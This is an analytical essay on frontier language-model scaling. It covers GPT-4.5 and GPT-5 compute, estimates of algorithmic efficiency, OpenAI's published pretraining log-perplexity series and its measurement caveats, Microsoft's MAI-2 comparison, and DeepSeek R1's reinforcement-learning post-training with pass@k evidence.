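OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the model used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists its price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o. OpenAI's launch video showed only small improvements over GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost about a fiftieth as much. Six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5.

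Benchmark results suggest that scaling was still working with GPT-4.5, although many people took the model as a sign that it had stopped. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, which Meta had released within eight months and presumably trained with similar methods. GPT-4.5's benchmark scores were on or above that trend. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 is 0.49 units above the original GPT-4, and their estimates imply that ten times the compute should add 0.28 to 0.46. Neither comparison isolates the effect of scaling, because OpenAI's post-training had also improved in the meantime and outsiders cannot test the base models.

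The extra compute seems to have improved GPT-4.5 about as much as expected. The model disappointed customers because they compared it with GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning models, which had come out since GPT-4, instead of with GPT-4 itself.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. It scored 2.65 on the same scale, a further gain of 0.56, and very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the new returns from post-training. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of improved post-training performs as well as one with $200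 million and $2 million under the old methods. Epoch AI cautions that the tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute and training data. Reinforcement learning requires running the model many times, which is slow and expensive with a large model, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

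The final training run shrank, but OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. An outsider who looks only at the final run misses the experiments used to develop the training method and any larger model that supplied training data.

A shortage of available chips ruled out a much larger GPT-5. Each whole-numbered GPT had used around 100 times the compute of the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that such a run would have needed at least 200,000. The run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and another estimate is that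 44% were already in use serving users.

Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that even GPT-4.5 needed more compute than a single cluster could supply, so OpenAI trained it across several. Repeating the hundredfold increase every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You calls unrealistic. He did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. Epoch AI nevertheless predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's published losses are indirect evidence about that forecast.

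### Getting more from each operation

A more efficient training method has the same effect as a bigger computing cluster. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same capability. If the old method needs C operations and the new one needs C / f, efficiency has improved f-fold. Despite its name, the measure usually includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

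Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency at the frontier improves about sixfold a year, but their range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. They assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the recipe. Ho and colleagues measured k within families of Llama models that share a recipe, then tracked how b rose from year to year among the most capable models. The yearly efficiency gain is e^(Δb / k), where Δb is the yearly rise in b. Because k divides the exponent, a small error in k changes the estimated gain substantially. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20 times. They do not know why k differs between the two families. If they follow the models with the most efficient recipes instead of the most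 capable ones, the central estimate rises to 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

Some estimates are higher because they measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is one example. Despite the title, the median of its slopes is a 16-fold fall per year, and the author expects about a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Critics replied that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or to have seen the questions in training. Followers can also train their models on the outputs of the leader's models. Catch-up progress can therefore be very fast even when the leader's own methods are improving slowly, so it is a poor guide to what caused a new record.

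Estimates that agree can also mislead, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that each have efficiency doubling about every six to eight months. Two of them measure training efficiency, while the third measures the cost of running a model, which the essay says has fallen mostly because of distillation.

Gundlach and colleagues question whether efficiency improves at a single yearly rate. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tried to find the source of this gain by removing innovations from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed. Most innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but the innovations together yielded only a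 7.9-fold improvement because they partly overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they varied the scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at the weaker of two performance levels and 29 times as efficient at the stronger one. They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which was the 2023 level on a trend for notable models but far less than the largest models of that year used. They estimated that at this scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers made training 352 times as efficient, and a better balance between model size and data multiplied efficiency by a further 3.7. With smaller innovations included, the total gain was a factor of 3,360, while the earlier estimate was 6.5 times as large.

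The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the exponent would change the result a great deal. But if efficiency does depend on scale, some of the apparent progress from new inventions comes from applying more compute to the transformer, which was invented in 2017. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but is always twice that of an ordinary transformer, so the same series of models shows no progress against the second baseline.

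Data may account for much of the rest. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares model recipes and open data sets from 2019 to 2025 in small experiments, and finds that better data produced more of the gain than better recipes did. The paper calls it naive to conclude that most progress in those years was data engineering. That caution is sensible if new architectures help only at large scale.

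Magic's experience supports the idea that scale matters. Many changes that helped its tiny models did nothing for big ones, so the company now tests each change on three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute. It attributes its claimed efficiency to tens of changes to architecture, data and training method, whose gains multiply.

These uncertainties make it hard to infer a secret technique from a model's performance. Even if a model performs as well as one trained with last year's methods on ten times the compute, the gain is within Ho and colleagues' range for one year of ordinary progress. A surprising gain at large scale may also come from a published method that looks unimpressive in small experiments but becomes valuable when a laboratory with enough chips tries it on a model a hundred times larger.

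## What OpenAI's published pretraining losses show

Developers seldom publish measures of how well pretraining has gone. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published Jakub Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which charted the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal for common limits on development, but they are also the best public evidence on whether OpenAI's recent gains began in pretraining. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which OpenAI held out of training, according to Hindustan Times. The notes page *Understanding Perplexity in Language Model Evaluation* mentions that OpenAI had highlighted the measure earlier, in a video about training GPT-4.5, but the company had not published the numbers.

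Perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity, the average of −ln p over the test tokens:

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

GPT-4's log-perplexity of about 0.91 is a perplexity of 2.48, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens. A log-perplexity of 0.76 is a perplexity of 2.14. This small difference compounds over a long text. For a typical passage of 100 tokens, the model with the lower log-perplexity gives the correct text a probability about three million (e^15) times as high.

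Pachocki calls these models compressors because good prediction and good compression are equivalent. A program using the model's predictions can store a token to which the model assigned probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so dividing the log-perplexity by ln 2 gives the average number of bits per token. GPT-4 could compress OpenAI's code to 1.31 bits per token, and the model with a loss of 0.76 could compress it to 1.10, about 16% less. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these losses can't be compared with losses on other kinds of text.

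### The series

Pachocki's text gives values for only three models. The other values come from his chart, and the table marks those known only from second-hand reports as "reportedly".

| Base model of | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2, except GPT-4.5 | reportedly 0.85 to 0.90 | 2.34 to 2.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | reportedly 0.871 | 2.39 |
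| GPT-6.2 | reportedly 0.761 | 2.14 |
| An unreleased model | reportedly 0.732 | 2.08 |

The figure for GPT-6.2 matches the 0.76 that Pachocki gives for the model behind the mathematics results, though he does not name that model.

The loss fell by 0.01 to 0.06 between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, or 0.004 to 0.022 a year. It fell by another 0.09 to 0.14 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 in less than a year, so the rate was at least 0.09 a year and possibly above 0.15. Whichever value in the reported range is right for GPT-5.2, the loss fell at least four times as fast in 2026 as in the years before. The fall in 2026 was also larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about 0.08.

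### The flat years

OpenAI's models improved greatly while their pretraining loss barely changed. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-5 scores 1.05 units above the original GPT-4, more than twice GPT-4.5's gain. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pachocki's account of the loss measure, log-perplexity, supports this conclusion. He notes that a model solves far harder problems when it writes out its reasoning, but that the reasoning does not improve its log-perplexity.

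GPT-4.5 is the exception. According to Mowshowitz, it scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 14 months later. It therefore predicted code better than GPT-5, yet GPT-5 was much more capable. This strengthens the case for post-training, because it shows that pretraining loss alone does not determine ability.

OpenAI's pretraining research may still have advanced during the two years when the loss stayed flat. A laboratory can use a more efficient recipe either to lower the loss or to reach the same loss with a smaller model that costs less to run. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to choose the cheaper model, since GPT-4.5 cost at least ten times as much per token as GPT-4o. A chart of loss against release date cannot distinguish that choice from a lack of research progress. Training compute for each model would settle the question, but Pachocki did not publish it alongside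 the losses.

Similar losses do not show that two products share a base model, because two separate pretraining runs can easily reach the same loss. Outsiders who want to know whether OpenAI reused a base model need other evidence.

### The fall in 2026

Since reinforcement learning does not change pretraining loss, OpenAI could have reached the lower losses in the second part of the series only by training new base models or by training old ones much further on text like the test set. New base models are the more likely explanation because the loss fell so much. Mowshowitz dates the improvement from GPT-5.3, but the reported value for GPT-5.4 is still within the earlier range, so most of the fall probably came later, between the spring and autumn of 2026. Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from automation.

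To calculate how much extra compute a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would require, using the scaling law L = E + k / C^γ, we need to know E, the irreducible loss. Pachocki says OpenAI does not know it. The table therefore lists estimates for several guesses of E and the two exponents used earlier. The estimates are in effective compute, which counts a more efficient recipe as if it were more hardware.

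| Assumed irreducible loss | Increase in effective compute, γ = 0.154 | Increase in effective compute, γ = 0.093 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3-fold | 7-fold |
| 0.4 | 10-fold | 42-fold |
| 0.6 | 73-fold | 1,200-fold |

These exponents come from other models and other text, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the same drop on the chart could represent a modest improvement or a vast one. Even the largest figure would not require a secret method. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of a sixfold efficiency gain each year compounds to more than 500-fold over the roughly three and a half years since GPT-4, not counting any chips OpenAI has added.

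The unknown floor also distorts the shape of the curve. As a model's loss approaches the floor, E, each further 0.01 drop takes more compute than the last. Pachocki expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger gains in ability near the floor. If he is right, progress would be accelerating even where the chart shows a straight line, and the steep fall in 2026 is an even sharper break in effective compute than it looks.

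### Whether low loss produced the new abilities

Pachocki ties each stage of OpenAI's history to a level of loss. At about 0.99, models could hold a fluent conversation. At about 0.91, they could use a chain of thought productively, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models. Below 0.8, he writes, "transformative capabilities" emerged in cybersecurity and mathematics.

Such thresholds are plausible, since Du, Zeng and colleagues found them on some tasks. But they held the data and architecture fixed, while OpenAI changed both over these years, along with post-training, tools and the amount of computation per answer. Mowshowitz could therefore be right that loss and ability simply improved together. The size of OpenAI's largest cluster, the number of agents it can run at once and the length of its models' reasoning would probably all correlate with the mathematics results as closely as the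 loss does.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 show how weak the link between pretraining loss and capability can be. If Mowshowitz has read the chart correctly, their losses are close, but OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 after disappointing reviews, while a version of GPT-5.5 set a record on Epoch AI's capability index. Pachocki could reply that GPT-4.5 had the same latent abilities and OpenAI had not yet learned to draw them out. That may well be true, but it would mean that later training can account for a large part of the difference between two products.

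OpenAI could test the claim directly by giving an older base model with a loss of about 0.87 and a newer one at 0.76 the same reinforcement learning, then running both on the same open problems with the same budget. If only the newer model produced proofs, the case for pretraining would be strong. OpenAI could then apply the older post-training to the newer base model to see how much it can do without the latest methods. The nearest public equivalent is Magic's comparison of a smaller and a larger model, although the two may not have had equal amounts of reinforcement learning.

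Another weakness is that nobody predicted the thresholds. Pachocki acknowledges that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development quoted by Mowshowitz, makes the same point more bluntly. Someone can match any model's abilities to its loss after the fact. Pachocki does make one forecast, that more transformative abilities will arrive between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would get from the unreleased model's reported 0.732 to 0.70 within about four months. The forecast will be hard to judge unless OpenAI says which abilities would count before it trains a model that reaches that range.

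PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also cites Google DeepMind researchers, who caution that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. A model gets a low score by predicting what programmers wrote, including their mistakes. It could get better at predicting a common bug without getting better at finding it.

### Possible faults in the measurement

The most concrete technical worry concerns the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the series may not correct for OpenAI's change from one tokenizer, called cl100k, to another, called o200k, which came in with GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so its value depends on how many tokens the text contains. To convert between tokenizers, one multiplies by the ratio of the token counts:

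loss per old token = loss per new token × (new token count / old token count)

If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a loss of 0.90 per new token is equivalent to 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 per old token. Each new token covers more text on average and is harder to predict, so comparing the losses without this correction makes the later model look worse than it is.

This error could hide real progress during the flat years, because GPT-4 used the old tokenizer and GPT-5.2 used the new one, so their losses are in different units. It could not create the fall in 2026 if OpenAI measured all of that year's models in the same units. The whole series from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 would become a steady decline only if the new tokenizer needed roughly 18% to 30% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code. If it needed 5% fewer, the bend in the series would remain.

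The choice of tokenizer can have a large effect on perplexity. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 language models from five families on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and found that tokenization shifted perplexity by up to 21.6%. That figure is for perplexity rather than its logarithm, and for prose rather than code, so it can't be used to correct OpenAI's chart. OpenAI could remove the doubt by publishing the losses per byte of text, because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

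OpenAI also admits, according to Mowshowitz, that the amount of held-out data is small, but random error alone is unlikely to explain the curve. If the surprise −ln p varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1.5, a plausible value for code, the average over 100,000 independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.005. Tokens in the same file are not independent, so the true error would be larger, but it would reach 0.1 only if the sample were equivalent to as few as a couple of hundred independent tokens. Every model is also tested on the same text, so an unusually difficult file raises all the scores and largely cancels out when they are compared.

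The sample is small and may also be unrepresentative, since it is all one company's code. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because the text they were trained on makes their skill at code a poor guide to their general ability. For recent models, losses on code may overstate general improvement. Developers have strong reasons to train on more and better code, because programming is one of their main products, and a base model trained on more code will predict code better even if its grasp of law or chemistry has not improved. A second series of losses on general text, which Pachocki considers informative for comparing old and new models, would show how much of the fall in loss is specific to programming.

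The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubts this but thinks it possible. A fixed snapshot of internal code is certainly vulnerable to one kind of artefact. Engineers copy and revise old code, so later training data could contain close variants of the held-out files even if OpenAI removed the files themselves, and a model trained on those variants would score well partly from memory. OpenAI could check for this by testing its models on code from an unrelated company.

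### A model from outside OpenAI

Microsoft supplied something close to such a check on the day the essay appeared. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, announced that the company's new base model, MAI-2 Base, scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set. He described this as "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's older MAI-1 Base had scored 0.878. Both figures are Microsoft's own, but the comparison avoids the tokenizer problem because Microsoft's models use the same tokenizer as OpenAI's. labindex's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a reference page on the earlier model, identifies the tokenizer as o200k.

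The gap between the two Microsoft models is useful because outsiders can estimate how much compute each one took. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives the earlier model 35 billion active parameters, and labindex puts its training data at 30 trillion tokens. The usual formula, 6 × active parameters × tokens, gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming that the earlier model is the one Suleyman calls MAI-1 Base. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that the newer model trained for 38 days in August and September on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. If each chip ran at 20% to 40% of a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, the run took between 2.6 × 10^25 and 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

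Microsoft therefore used about four to eight times as much compute to lower the loss by 0.059. With an irreducible loss between 0.4 and 0.6, the scaling law predicts that this would take 2 to 13 times as much. Scaling alone is enough to explain a fall of this size, and so is scaling combined with a better recipe. The fall also makes it less likely that OpenAI's curve reflects only its models' growing familiarity with OpenAI's own code, because Microsoft's models improved on the same files, presumably without having trained on them.

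MAI-2 may also help to explain the early part of OpenAI's fall. According to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, Suleyman told a staff meeting on 15 October that Microsoft had a stronger base model than Sol's and had trained it with a quarter of the compute. By November the claim had weakened from "stronger" to "the same ballpark", and nobody outside has verified the compute ratio. If the ratio is roughly right, Sol's base model took between 1 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, around the low end of the range that Epoch AI's hardware estimate implies for GPT-4.5. OpenAI would then have spent the first half of 2026 returning to the pretraining scale it had reached in early 2025, this time with post-training that could make use of it. That would fit Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses.

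Microsoft, however, is only partly independent of OpenAI. It owns part of the company and, according to Exame, holds a licence to its models and intellectual property until 2032. Suleyman's comparison relied on technical information that Microsoft had about OpenAI's models. Microsoft's result of about 0.82 shows that OpenAI's staff are not the only people who can reach that level, but Microsoft could have learned part of the method from OpenAI. The result also does not show how OpenAI got below 0.8, where Pachocki places the new abilities.

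A score from a competitor with no such ties would be worth more. Suleyman expects that laboratories with different tokenizers will have to report bits per byte:

bits per byte = log-perplexity × number of tokens / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Microsoft AI had already published this measure for its earlier base model on held-out code, question answering, science and mathematics. This range also addresses the objection that one codebase is too narrow. Laboratories would still need a shared test set, and Suleyman describes Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test set as a special case.

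Anthropic's figures would be the most informative, because its models seemed to improve sharply at about the same time. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that METR saw equivalent losses for Anthropic's models and that they appear in the unredacted version of its report, though he says he has no inside information. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to publish the losses, but noted that the company had just sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. Disclosing a number that was missing from its prospectus could expose it to lawsuits.

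Microsoft's MAI-2 could also provide a fairer test of Pachocki's thresholds than OpenAI's own history does. Its post-training was still under way in mid-October. Once Microsoft has finished, testers can compare MAI-2 with GPT-5.6 Sol under the same harness and budget. If the two perform alike across many subjects, base-model loss will look like a good guide to ability even across companies. If Sol is far ahead, most of the difference must come from what each company did after pretraining.

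## New post-training on an old base model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base model of V3, which it had released the month before, rather than pretraining a new model. The further training took about 12 days on 512 chips. DeepSeek published both models and much of the method, so R1 is the best public record of how much post-training can improve an existing base model.

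### How a developer reuses a checkpoint

The developer usually goes back to the saved base model instead of the finished product, because post-training tends to make a model's answers more alike and reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to choose from. In its first experiment, DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate human-written answers, because it hypothesized that human examples would limit what the model explored.

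Before new post-training, a developer can update an old base model with mid-training. DeepSeek says V3's pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and credits this for the model's ability to produce plausible candidate solutions. A base model that lacked such text could be trained on it during mid-training.

Next the developer collects questions whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek's set included about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Reinforcement learning on these questions makes the model's chains of thought longer, so the developer raises the length limit as training proceeds. After more training to make the answers readable and polite, the developer releases the model under a new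 name.

New post-training on an old base model is cheaper and faster than a new pretraining run. Because the number of parameters stays the same, the model runs on the developer's existing chips and serving software at the same cost per token. Reinforcement learning is also faster on a smaller base model, which was probably one reason OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5.

### From V3 to R1

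V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, puts V3's training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.5 million. Counting only the active parameters, the usual formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues used a figure nearly 20 times as large.

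DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes an experiment called R1-Zero, in which the company applied reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base model. DeepSeek rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for using the required format, and gave it no guidance on how to reason.

The algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO does without it by comparing the model's attempts at one question with each other. Each attempt *i* receives a reward r_i, and its advantage is

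A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, of which four are correct and score 1 while the others score 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

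Training then adjusts the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over questions:

J = (1/G) × Σ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β × D

G is the number of attempts in the group, and ρ_i is the probability that the updated model gives to attempt *i*, divided by the probability that the model that wrote it gave. The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to change the model too much in one update. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it changed in total.

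R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. DeepSeek tracked its progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common answer among 16 attempts, the score was 86.7%.

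Part of the climb was abrupt because DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Accuracy and answer length both jumped. DeepSeek also reports an "aha moment", when the model began to use the word "wait" much more often as it reconsidered its work. Use of the word rose most sharply after step 8,000, so the longer limit may have caused part of the increase.

R1-Zero's answers mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek rewrote several thousand of them in a conversational style, fine-tuned the V3 base model on them and applied reinforcement learning again. It used the resulting checkpoint to generate about 600,000 correct solutions and added 200,000 examples of other tasks. It then started again from the V3 base model and trained it on the whole collection. A last round of reinforcement learning produced R1. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely above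 R1-Zero, but on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well people would like the answers, it scored 87.6%, compared with 24.7% for R1-Zero.

DeepSeek estimates that the final runs cost $294,000, assuming $2 per chip-hour: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating data and $82,000 for R1. That is about 5% of the cost of training V3. The total excludes the cost of training V3 and of earlier trials on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, so a company without a strong base model could not have made R1 for that sum.

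R1's development can be traced through earlier work. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024. V3's pretraining data runs to July of that year, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) described the base model in December. The trials on the smaller model came before the full-sized runs. Yet a customer who used V3 in December and R1 in January would have seen the AIME score double in about a month, from 39.2% to 79.8%. V3's score was higher than R1-Zero's starting score because V3, unlike its base model, had already had ordinary post-training.

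AIME 2024 took place before V3's knowledge cut-off, so the base model could have seen the questions. DeepSeek removed text that shared ten-token sequences with its test questions, but concedes this would miss paraphrases. A Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the cut-off is a better check. V3 scored 43.2% on it, R1-Zero 88.1% and R1 78.8%, so memorised questions cannot explain most of the gain.

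### The gap between GPT-4o and o1

OpenAI's o1 showed a similar gain over GPT-4o a few months earlier. The table combines both pairs from DeepSeek's comparison, which uses the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 79.2% | 39.2% | 79.8% |
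| Codeforces (competition programming, rating) | 759 | 2,061 | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9% | 75.7% | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 38.8% | 48.9% | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.2% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 90.8% |

Both companies' gains are very large in competition mathematics and programming and small in factual knowledge, as reinforcement learning on checkable answers should produce. DeepSeek's gain on SWE-bench was smaller, even though a program can check software repairs too. DeepSeek explains that those checks take a long time to run and that it had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks.

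The claim that o1 shares GPT-4o's base model is an inference. The similar pattern of scores makes it plausible, but OpenAI could have got the same pattern by applying reinforcement learning to a newer base model of about the same quality. The scores therefore support the view that new post-training caused the gain, but they don't show which base model OpenAI used.

### New ability or better use of an old one

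The V3 base model already answered 15.6% of AIME attempts correctly, so R1-Zero had many correct answers to learn from. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the work, concludes that pretrained checkpoints already hold substantial potential for complex reasoning. If reinforcement learning can only bring out that potential, a developer who keeps post-training the same base model will eventually stop seeing gains.

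Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested for such a ceiling with a measure called pass@k. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. In practice, testers generate n attempts, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

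pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of k attempts contains no correct one. With 3 correct attempts out of 256, pass@10 is about 11%.

A model can improve on pass@1 and get worse on pass@256. On a test of two problems, a base model might solve the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time, for an average pass@1 of 6% and a pass@256 of over 99%. If, after reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second, its pass@1 rises to 45% and its pass@256 drops to 50%.

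Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The table shows how one model, Qwen2.5-7B, performed as they trained it on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
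| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In another comparison, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that the base model had missed. Yue and colleagues also showed that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it might have written them itself. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at finding good solutions it could already produce, but adds no new kind of reasoning.

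Lucky guesses are a problem with this test. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and some of the comparisons allowed 1,024 attempts, which gives random guessing a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that were easiest to guess and read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had a valid solution to five of the six they could judge. This suggests it wasn't only guessing, but six problems is a small sample. The programming results are stronger evidence because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests, and the base models caught up there too.

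The results are weaker evidence about the largest models. The base models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and the run in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. After step 150, the model's single-attempt score kept rising on the training problems but barely changed on new ones, so it was probably memorising a small set. A larger and more varied set might have preserved more of the model's breadth. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could eventually take a model past its base. Allowing 32 attempts per question during training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher.

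*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites other research with better results. In some of this work, longer, carefully controlled training widened the range of problems a model could solve. Other studies found more benefit from reinforcement learning when they graded the reasoning as well as the final answer.

Cai and colleagues trace the ceiling to the groups in which every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains no success about 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO. Problems the model cannot solve never produce a signal. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls GRPO the de facto algorithm for this kind of training and notes that sparse rewards are a particularly severe problem in subjects or styles of reasoning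 that are new to the model.

To get round this, Cai and colleagues first gave each model 256 attempts at every problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They picked ten problems just inside that limit and ten just outside, showed the model a teacher's worked solutions, and then applied ordinary GRPO. They repeated the cycle three times on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. This newest result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding about plain reinforcement learning on small models, and shows that a few dozen outside examples can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

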